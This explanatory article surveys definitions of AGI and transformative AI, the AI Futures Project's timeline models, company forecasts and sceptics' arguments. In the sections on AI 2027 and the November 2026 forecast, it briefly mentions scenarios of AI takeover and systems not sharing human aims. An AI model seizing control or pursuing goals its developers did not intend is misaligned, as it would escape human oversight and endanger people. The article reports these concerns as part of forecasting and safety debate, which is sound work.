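# Forecasts of transformative AI short of AGI, and the dispute over AGI hype

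## AGI, transformative AI and the range of forecasts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Researchers have never agreed on an exact definition, and they disagree even more about when such a system will exist, whether present methods can produce it, and whether AI must be general to upend economies and governments. Some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research within a year or two and to transform the world soon afterwards. Others think AGI is far off, and a third group expects very large changes that unfold over decades. These groups often misunderstand one another because they use the same terms to mean different things.

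### From outsiders' slogan to contract term

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on future technology and its dangers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reproduces his definition, which covers machines that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. The term did not catch on then. Ben Goertzel describes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* how it came into use a few years later. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too controversial, so Goertzel asked friends for a better one, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel disliked the existing term, "strong AI", partly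 because it implied that all other AI was weak, when the chess computer Deep Blue was plainly not weak at chess. He also had doubts about the new name, since no real system is completely general.

Goertzel recalls in George Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that in the 1990s, during one of the field's periodic slumps, people thought you were "a nutcase" if you talked about building real thinking machines. Legg helped carry the idea into business in 2010, when he founded the London company DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes Hassabis faltering on a San Francisco stage that August before he said "AGI", at a conference he attended mainly to get a minute with its funder, the investor Peter Thiel. Thiel put in £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised, and Google bought the company in 2014 for $600 million.

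In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and said its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The next year, two of its founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in *The OpenAI Mission* that the company had adopted a new legal structure partly because it needed to raise more capital to build AGI.

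Much of that capital came from Microsoft, under a contract that gave the term AGI legal force. Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) follows the wording over seven years. Microsoft was to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, but the Charter's definition was too vague to establish when that had happened. According to documents that The Information reported on in 2024, the companies agreed that AGI would count as achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit for its earliest investors. This test measures commercial success, and a company could in principle pass it with quite narrow software. In October 2025 the two firms made an independent expert panel responsible for verifying AGI. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments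 to Microsoft would continue whatever its technology achieved, and Willison concluded that the clause no longer applied. A day earlier OpenAI had issued new principles that, as Euronews (2026) reported, put less weight on AGI and more on getting its products widely used. In September it released a model called Astra and said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent, a claim whose truth depends on the definition of AGI.

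### Defining AI by its effects

Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, proposed the term "transformative AI" for, roughly, AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, and wanted to know which developments in AI deserved its funding. For that purpose, it hardly mattered whether a machine had a humanlike mind.

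That leaves a lot to judgement, so Karnofsky added a more detailed version with three conditions, any one of which is enough. AI might be able to do all the work human scientists do in developing some other technology, which then drives a transition on that scale. It might be able to perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of hiring people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Or an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might itself become the main cause of the transition. He thought anything meeting the detailed version would quite likely meet the rough one, though neither strictly implies the other.

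Readers tended to underestimate the scale of change that "transformative AI" was meant to describe. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Luke Muehlhauser blamed popular talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The change that followed the first industrial revolution is far larger than anything else on the chart, including the effects of the Black Death, both world wars and later waves of industrial technology.

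Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, thought one threshold too coarse and proposed three levels. At every level the change must be practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it even with the will, the knowledge and the resources. The levels differ in how much of life the change reaches and in how extreme it is:

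- *Narrowly transformative AI* permanently alters one domain, as nuclear weapons altered warfare.
- *Transformative AI* reaches most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and raises productivity across the economy.
- *Radically transformative AI* also shifts the basic measures of human progress as sharply as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

Karnofsky's "transformative AI" therefore corresponds to their top level, while their own "transformative AI" means a smaller change, comparable to the one electricity brought. Most of the forecasts below concern the larger change. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), a survey of experts, defines the term differently, as AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work. A collection of narrow systems would qualify. This definition is very close to OpenAI's definition of AGI.

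Still, an AI system could meet the definition of AGI or of transformative AI without meeting both. Karnofsky imagined a system that analyses the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments to test them. Suppose it did this better than any laboratory but could do nothing else, such as run a shop or argue a court case. It would be transformative without being general if it accelerated technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The first large language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text, are an example of the reverse. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues in Musser's article that they already amounted to AGI, because the range of things one could ask of them was open-ended. But they were barely articulate, and they changed very little. As Musser points out, generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator,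 for example, is superhuman only at arithmetic. A machine that matched every professional but cost a thousand times their salary to run would also satisfy most definitions of AGI but fail Karnofsky's test about jobs.

### Superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Karnofsky takes his definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who describes an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain of interest. Even a very strong chess program does not qualify, because it excels in only one domain. Goertzel and the other early advocates of AGI expected superintelligence to follow AGI eventually, since they saw no reason why AI would stop improving at the human level.

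Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI builds better AI, which then does that work better still. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s, whom Vernor Vinge quotes in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Good imagined a machine that surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same. The argument shows that a loop is possible, but not how fast it would run. The loop slows down if the remaining problems get harder faster than AI gets better at solving them. It also doesn't need a definite starting date. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, treats it as having begun in earnest when humans are increasingly out of the work and each gain visibly speeds up the next.

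### How fast, and how good

People who write about AI often sort one another into optimists and pessimists, but these labels conflate how quickly AI will advance with whether the result will be good.

The confusion is easiest to see among people who expect rapid progress. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and colleagues, 2026). All the forecasters thought that an AI able to replace a leading company's whole research staff would probably arrive in 2027. They called it incredibly urgent to pause or substantially slow frontier development, because they do not believe the companies are on course to make such a system share human aims. Two months earlier, OpenAI had described AGI as present or imminent while launching a new model. An OpenAI executive who believed that statement and a safety researcher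 who believed the November forecast would have similar timelines, but they would disagree about what to do before those dates and what would come after.

People who expect slow progress are divided in the same way. Karnofsky quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng said the problem might be hundreds of years away, so there was nothing useful to do about it. According to Hodson, Thiel said at the 2009 conference that his greatest fear was that the "Singularity", the runaway growth of machine intelligence, would take too long to come and leave the world in economic decline. Someone who expects no AGI at all can still expect serious harm. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that the AI of their own day could permanently increase states' power to watch their citizens, even without further technical progress.

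In the debate over dates, "bullish" describes a forecast of transformative AI within a few years, whether the forecaster welcomes or dreads it. "Sceptical" describes a forecast that AGI is far off or can't be reached with present methods.

### Three groups of forecasts

A forecast of when AI will reach some milestone is called a timeline, and usually consists of a median date with a spread around it. Mowshowitz lists several different milestones that people use the word for, including the arrival of a system with a given ability, the first real impact on the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer affect the outcome. A forecaster could expect the first in 2028 and the second much later without contradiction.

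The bullish group mostly gives dates between 2027 and about 2030. Dan Williams, a sympathetic critic, breaks its view into three claims in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026): AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, the resulting loop will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will remake the world very shortly after it arrives. The best-known forecasters in the group are the AI Futures Project, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. They forecast an automated research staff in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz puts the chance of an automated research staff in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

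These dates change quickly, and the forecasts cover wide ranges. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an earlier milestone, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In the group's August forecasts, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Halstead gave that milestone a 60% chance by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. By November, after METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, these forecasts had all moved sharply earlier.

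Sceptics think that present systems lack something that more computing power and data will not supply. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI, tells Musser that a truly intelligent machine would not need to read the entire Internet; it would read far less than a person does and learn more from it. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. Forecasts of this sort depend on an idea that nobody has had yet, so they often don't include a year, and when they do, it is usually a decade or more away. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone wrote in 2019 that many people thought radical transformation was hundreds or thousands of years away, or impossible. Such figures are a poor guide to what informed sceptics expect after the progress since then.

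The middle group expects AI to change the world greatly, over decades. It includes Arvind Narayanan, co-author of the essay "AI as Normal Technology", and Williams himself leans towards this view. Williams calls it "responsible AI scepticism", but its holders accept that AI abilities are growing fast and could in principle match human ones. Compared with the bullish group, they expect slower self-improvement, patchier and less powerful superintelligence, and effects that spread gradually, as those of electricity and the internet did. They therefore date changes in society more than the abilities of a model, which makes their forecasts hard to compare with one like "2027".

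Bullish forecasters and sceptics disagree mainly about what AI can do. Much of the measured progress is on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing code that must pass tests or producing a formal proof. The two sides dispute whether this progress carries over to open-ended work, where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one. Research is largely open-ended, so the case for a fast loop depends on whether it does. The middle group often accepts the claims about AI's abilities but doubts that rapid transformation would follow, because even a very capable system needs experiments that take time, firms that reorganise around it and institutions willing to trust it. Bullish forecasters reply that a superintelligence would find ways around most of these delays. Bullish forecasters and sceptics also differ in method. Bullish forecasters can point to milestones that AI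 reached sooner than professional forecasters expected, while Williams's sceptics start from the rarity of extraordinary transformations and ask for correspondingly strong evidence before they expect the largest one in history within a few years.

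## The forecast that AI will automate its own research within a few years

The case for this forecast starts from the fact that AI research is mostly computer work. Staff at an AI company write code, run experiments and decide what to try next. If AI does a growing share of this work, recursive self-improvement can begin even if the company hires no one new. AI only has to be good at this one job, which its developers know well because they do it themselves.

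Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues for this forecast using the company's own records. By May 2026, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic also tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make that code run as fast as possible. The average speedup rose from about 3x in May 2025 to about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

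Anthropic concedes that Claude is still much weaker at choosing which problems are worth working on. It argues that this matters less than it seems, because big new ideas in AI arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. People who only had to set directions could steer far more work than they do now. Claude's judgement may also be improving. Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models for a better next step. A separate Claude preferred the model's suggestion to the human's in 51% of cases for the best model of November 2025, and in 64% for the best model of April 2026. Because the humans had gone wrong in every case, the figures can't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers, but they do suggest that newer models are better at this than older ones. Anthropic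 accepts that progress might stall, but thinks this unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept improving along the same curve.

### *AI 2027* and its milestones

The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed version of this argument. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes one possible scenario in which AI takes over AI research, with one ending in which development slows down and another in which the race continues. It predicts that the impact of superhuman AI over the following decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group wanted to work through what an AI takeover would look like, because many people talked about one without doing so.

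The year in the title of *AI 2027* was the one the group thought most likely, not its median, though many readers took it as a confident prediction. If a forecaster thinks AGI might come soon but might also take decades, the possible late dates push the median past the most likely year. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI when *AI 2027* was published as 2028 and Lifland's as 2031.

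The group considers "AGI" too vague to forecast and uses more precise milestones instead. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines the main ones:

- An *Automated Coder* can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. More exactly, it would get as much done by itself, on 5% of the company's computing power, as today's human coders would without AI.
- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* can also match the company's best researcher in "research taste", meaning skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. It makes all the human researchers obsolete.
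- A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* matches or beats the leading human specialists at nearly every cognitive task. Given three months and the resources of a large technology company, it could automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. When the group does say "AGI", this is usually what it means.
- *Artificial superintelligence* is as far again beyond the best humans: the gap between it and them is twice the gap between them and the median professional.

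### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Model is a simulation that the group uses to date these milestones. Its main quantity is effective compute, the amount of computation it would take to train an equally capable AI with present-day methods. A company can raise it by using more chips or by finding better methods:

effective compute = training compute × software efficiency

If a company doubles its training compute and also finds methods that get the same result with a third of the computation, its effective compute rises sixfold.

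The simulation then converts effective compute into the share of coding tasks that AI can do. This share follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling. The group sets the ceiling at 105% by default, so that the curve passes 100% at some finite level of ability. At that point, an Automated Coder exists. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, people would always remain better at some coding tasks. The effective compute required for full automation is hard to estimate. The original version estimated it by extending METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task an AI can complete.

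Automated coding lets the company run more experiments, but with diminishing returns. Under Kokotajlo's settings, the speedup from extra coders is roughly the square root of their number, so a hundred times as much coding labour gets the work done only about ten times as fast. Experiments also use chips, so once code takes almost no effort to produce, the supply of chips limits how many the company can run.

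Research taste determines how much the company learns from each experiment. In the original settings, a top researcher gets about 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as a median researcher. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI gradually takes over from the human researchers it surpasses.

Multiplying taste by the rate of experiments gives research effort, R. Software efficiency, S, then improves according to a standard equation from the economics of research:

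dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

Dividing both sides by S gives a growth rate of R/S^β, where β describes how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a company that has made its software four times as efficient needs twice the research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate. A higher S also raises effective compute, which increases automation and taste, which in turn increase R. Progress accelerates if R grows faster than S^β and slows down if R grows more slowly.

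The simulation can therefore produce an explosion or a fizzle. With Lifland's December 2025 settings, improvements in research taste alone did not sustain an explosion in the median case, because each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, the doublings got faster. Growth in the chip supply adds to the effect of research taste, and Lifland also allowed for AI speeding up chip design and production, which the simulation omits. After these adjustments, he gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow an Automated Coder within a year, and a 60% chance that it would follow within three.

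### Dating the Automated Coder from uplift

In August 2026, the group introduced a much simpler way to date the Automated Coder, based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help at all, so the AI Futures Project looks at the excess over 1 and assumes that it doubles at regular intervals. If uplift is now u₀ and the excess doubles every d months, then after t months:

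uplift = 1 + (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from mid-August 2026, that gives May 2028. Other plausible inputs give quite different dates:

| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Time to Automated Coder | Date |
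|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | 9 months | May 2027 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 months | spring 2030 |

The required uplift has little effect on the forecast. Raising it to 32x, the median in the full AI Futures Model, delays the forecast date by less than four months. This is why the group prefers uplift to time horizons, since nobody knows how long a task an Automated Coder would have to complete. The present uplift and the doubling time matter far more. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x, from a METR study of programmers, as roughly the lowest credible value for present uplift. The 4x present uplift and the 3.5-month doubling time come from surveys of Anthropic's staff.

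Those surveys put uplift at 1.25x with one model and at 4x with another seven months later. The gain above 1x therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this doubling time to 3.5 months because the later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend. But the two figures are not directly comparable, because 1.25x is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and 4x is a geometric mean from a different survey.

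Staff may also overestimate how much AI helps them. The group thinks they probably do, but says this affects the doubling time only if the bias is growing. That is right if people always exaggerate the excess over 1x by the same proportion, but the starting point would still be wrong. If the true uplift were 2x when staff reported 4x, the excess would be 1 rather than 3, and with a 3.5-month doubling time the uplift would reach 20x about five and a half months later than calculated.

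### Later, then earlier

The group's forecasts for AGI have moved a long way in both directions. Kokotajlo's median was about 2070 in 2018, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 after he joined OpenAI in 2022. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. By January 2026, nine months after they published *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had slipped to December 2030 and Lifland's to January 2035, according to the AI Futures Project.

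Most of that delay came from corrections to the group's own modelling. With Lifland's settings, the new simulation of December 2025 put full automation of coding three to five years later than the one behind *AI 2027*. The earlier version had inadvertently assumed that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever, even though improvements get harder to find. A bug had also exaggerated how much AI would help before it could automate coding completely. In the comparison that gives a five-year delay, changes to how the simulation handled AI's help with research accounted for about two years. The other three came from slower expected growth in chips and staff, the need for chips to run experiments, and revised estimates of other inputs.

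In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts earlier again. The AI Futures Project explained that they now thought METR's time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months, rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder from an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years to 80% on one-year tasks, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median forecast for an Automated Coder moved to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

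By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The three used the same simulation but differed by more than two years, and Lifland gave a 10% chance that no Automated Coder would exist before October 2070. The group had by then added uplift and AI companies' revenue as alternatives to time horizons. Kokotajlo found it somewhat reassuring that all three methods gave him similar dates. But he had guessed the inputs to each, and the group acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their existing beliefs.

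### The forecast of November 2026

The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as in the past and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This put AI's contribution about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The effect is much bigger than making staff 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on chips.

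The AI Futures Model had not predicted this. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speedup of at least 1.7x by November. The group acknowledged this and looked for the cause, but reached no firm conclusion. All its forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. In August, Kokotajlo had given that milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

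They used several methods to date it:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, assuming exponential growth | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much uplift each extra point of measured capability brings | July or December 2027 |
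| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson, assuming that better software alone can sustain an explosion | 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7x estimate | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date, and it depends heavily on METR's estimate. The AI Futures Model runs many simulations with different inputs, and the group discarded those in which AI was not yet speeding up progress by about 1.7x. Because such a speedup was very unlikely under the model, the remaining simulations are a small, unusually fast minority. If the true figure is lower, the group kept the wrong simulations. The date moved later when the group also required a speedup of 1.2x in May 2026, because this implied slower growth between May and November than in most of the remaining simulations.

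The straight-line methods don't have this problem, and most still point to 2027. They leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more of the work, which should make their estimates conservative. But the methods are not independent, because most rely on data from Anthropic or on METR's interpretation of it.

Other forecasters also revised their forecasts. Mowshowitz reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a risk of AI takeover within a year. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but thinks they should have come months earlier, since METR largely confirmed what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own progress. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than only a possibility.

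### What the companies' leaders forecast

When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. The heads of Google DeepMind and OpenAI have since predicted earlier dates, though the two define AGI differently.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind changed his AGI forecast twice in 2026, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report. In April, he thought AGI very likely within five years. In June, he gave a range of three to five years, and in October he told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was two to three years away, or late 2028 to late 2029. He expects AGI's impact to be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution and to come ten times as fast.

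Hassabis defines AGI as having all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, including original thought. In February he proposed a test that would train an AI only on the science known before 1901 and see whether it could work out by itself what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity (程, 2026, *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*). A system could fail this test and still meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, which concerns economically valuable work. OpenAI's statement in September 2026 that AGI may have arrived or become imminent is therefore not necessarily a more bullish forecast than Hassabis's.

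Anthropic gave the earliest date of the three. It predicted that "powerful AI", the term its chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers to AGI, would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction, tries to make it precise enough to be proved wrong, and concludes that the prediction will probably turn out to be wrong. Anthropic is less specific in *When AI builds itself*. It expects that in 2027 AI could handle tasks that take a person weeks, but its chart of the stages of automation dates the last stage, in which AI builds its own successor, only as "20XX?".

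### How much of the forecast rests on judgement

The AI Futures Model has 33 adjustable inputs, and data support only some of them. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, points to the input that determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier to achieve than the one before. Changing it can move the model's forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

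The group expects the doublings to get easier because AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, which would make its time horizon infinite. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so the trend must speed up at some point. A reader of the December post objected that an AI only has to beat people on the longest task that fits into a human career, which is finite and so within reach of steady doubling. Kokotajlo kept his view, but the AI Futures Project replied that the alternative was reasonable and that users can select it. With his December 2025 settings, switching to steady doubling delayed the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

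Kwa built a simpler model with eight inputs and no time horizons. If AI does a fraction f of the research tasks and people concentrate on the rest, labour becomes 1/(1−f) times as productive, which means twice as productive when AI does half the tasks and a hundred times when it does 99%. Kwa chose cautious assumptions, including that AI never automates the work completely, but the model still reached 99% automation in 2032 in the median case. This supports the claim that AI research could be almost fully automated within a decade, but not any particular year. Kwa describes these inputs as educated guesses too, and thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone slows it down. Sceptics expect progress to stall, and a model that extends present trends can't show whether they are right.

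The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters who refuse to build models still rely on guesses, but other people can't inspect those guesses or see how changing them would affect the forecast. The group says that nobody should trust its model completely, and it publishes the inputs so that readers can change them. It also thinks that extending measured trends has worked better in the past than intuition alone. This is a good reason to use the model, but the date it produces is still imprecise because one uncertain input can move it by two decades.

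Self-reported uplift has become a larger problem since the November forecast. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely accepted METR's findings, and calculated that they would follow if AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast. Some staff polls gave higher figures, up to 12x. But Tadepalli then calculated that a 7x speedup would imply that Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up about 40% of their team's headcount to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. On the same assumptions, that implies a speedup of only about 1.3x. This figure understates the total help that researchers get, because the comparison is with an older AI rather than with none, but it is a reasonable guide to how much the newest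 models have added.

Tadepalli also thinks that chips explain more of the acceleration than METR allowed. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a main cause, but it did not rule out faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, and doubling the supply beyond its usual trend would by itself speed up progress by about 1.24x. If Anthropic did this, AI's own contribution is smaller than the 1.7x the November forecast relies on.

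Even if the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher is right, a forecast of AI that outperforms experts in every field needs separate evidence. METR studied progress in AI research at one company. An AI could take over that work and still improve slowly at medicine or management, where useful data may be scarce and good results hard to recognise. The AI Futures Project expects an automated research staff to overcome such obstacles quickly, but it describes the way its model converts research ability into general ability as very rough.

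## The view that present methods will not reach AGI

In a 2025 survey by the AAAI, a professional association for AI, about three quarters of the researchers who responded thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Few researchers who hold this view deny that today's AI is useful or that it is getting better at programming, but the best-known sceptics disagree about what large language models lack.

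The arguments for this view start from how companies build language models. Companies first train a neural network to predict the next word, which adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. They then train it further, partly by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check. After release, the weights normally stay fixed, however many people use the model.

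### A model of the physical world

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on neural networks. He left Meta after 12 years as its chief AI scientist to found AMI Labs, which raised a reported $1 billion to build "world models", according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). A world model predicts what will happen if someone takes a given action in a given situation. A robot with one could compare the likely results of several actions before moving.

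LeCun accepts that language models are good at code and mathematics. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese news report, he says this is because sequences of symbols are predictable, while most information about the real world is much harder to predict. A language model can give a probability to each word in its limited vocabulary, but nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video, and most of their details, such as the movement of leaves in the wind, are unpredictable and unimportant. LeCun's alternative, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts an abstract description of what comes next, for example that a car will turn left. In September 2026 he dismissed predicting pixels as a false problem, according to 雷峰网's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*.

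He thinks that more text can't close the gap, because text contains too little information about the world. In his talks he supports this with a rough calculation. A large language model learns from about 100 trillion bytes of text, which a person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second:

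16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 115 trillion bytes

A small child has received as much data through the eyes as a language model gets from nearly all the text online. In November 2026, LeCun repeated that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence (IT之家, *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能*).

However, the calculation counts raw signals, and one moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, so much of the data is redundant. People born blind receive almost none of this visual data and grow up with normal intelligence. Leading models now also learn from images and video, so a limit on text alone would not apply to them. LeCun's case therefore depends on the narrower claim that predicting words or pixels is the wrong thing to train a system to do.

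### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. In September 2025 he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that language models learn to predict what a person would say, whereas an intelligent system has to predict what will happen. He also thinks that they lack goals, and that they have no basis for improving during ordinary conversation because they get no signal of whether their answers are right.

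Sutton wants continual learning, which means learning all the time from what happens, not only during a training period. His former student Khurram Javed gives an example in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Some people lose proprioception, the sense that tells them where their limbs are, and at first can't walk. Over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet, replacing a skill that had worked for decades. A language model can use a correction while the conversation is in its context, and it can reread saved notes later. But its weights don't change, so it doesn't develop a new skill as the patient does.

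Javed acknowledges some exceptions, such as the company behind the coding tool Cursor, which updates some of its models from the way people use them. But it pools everyone's data, so users can't teach their own copy anything specific. A more basic difficulty is "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network that learns new material tends to lose what it learned before. Sutton calls this problem "totally curable".

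Sutton thinks more data won't solve the problem because the internet is finite and the world is far more complex than any system that has to act in it, an idea he and Javed call the "big world hypothesis". AI companies try to make up the shortage by generating artificial training data, which Sutton considers a big mistake. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. Human experts would have to work out which data to generate for it, unless it could learn from its own flights. The interviewer objected that self-driving car companies have trained successfully in simulation, and Javed replied that large teams of engineers had to keep correcting those simulations. But companies will pay for those engineers where the work is valuable enough, so the need for them may still leave room for a great deal of automation.

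Sutton's own design is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". The system sets itself small problems, learns a skill for solving each, and learns what each skill leads to, so it can plan in large steps without working through every movement. 胡 (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* that Sutton admits nobody can build the whole of it yet. In July 2026 he left the company Keen to start Oak Lab with Javed. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that they want an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

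### New skills and exact rules

François Chollet, a former Google researcher, argued in a 2019 paper that a system's intelligence is how efficiently it acquires new skills, not how many it has. A closely related term is sample efficiency, or how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level. In LeCun's example, a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while companies have used millions of miles of driving to train cars that still can't go everywhere a person can. The comparison is not quite fair, because the teenager has also spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move. But sceptics think that models are poor at applying earlier learning to a new task, as the teenager does.

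Chollet argues that more training data widens the range of tasks a model has practised but does not make it quicker to learn an unfamiliar one. He designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to distinguish practised skill from the ability to learn. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. As an alternative to language models, Chollet proposes program synthesis, in which a system searches for a short program that reproduces the examples, while a neural network suggests which programs to try first. He has also said that OpenAI's success with language models delayed AGI, a remark that Afifi-Sabet (2026) discusses in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*.

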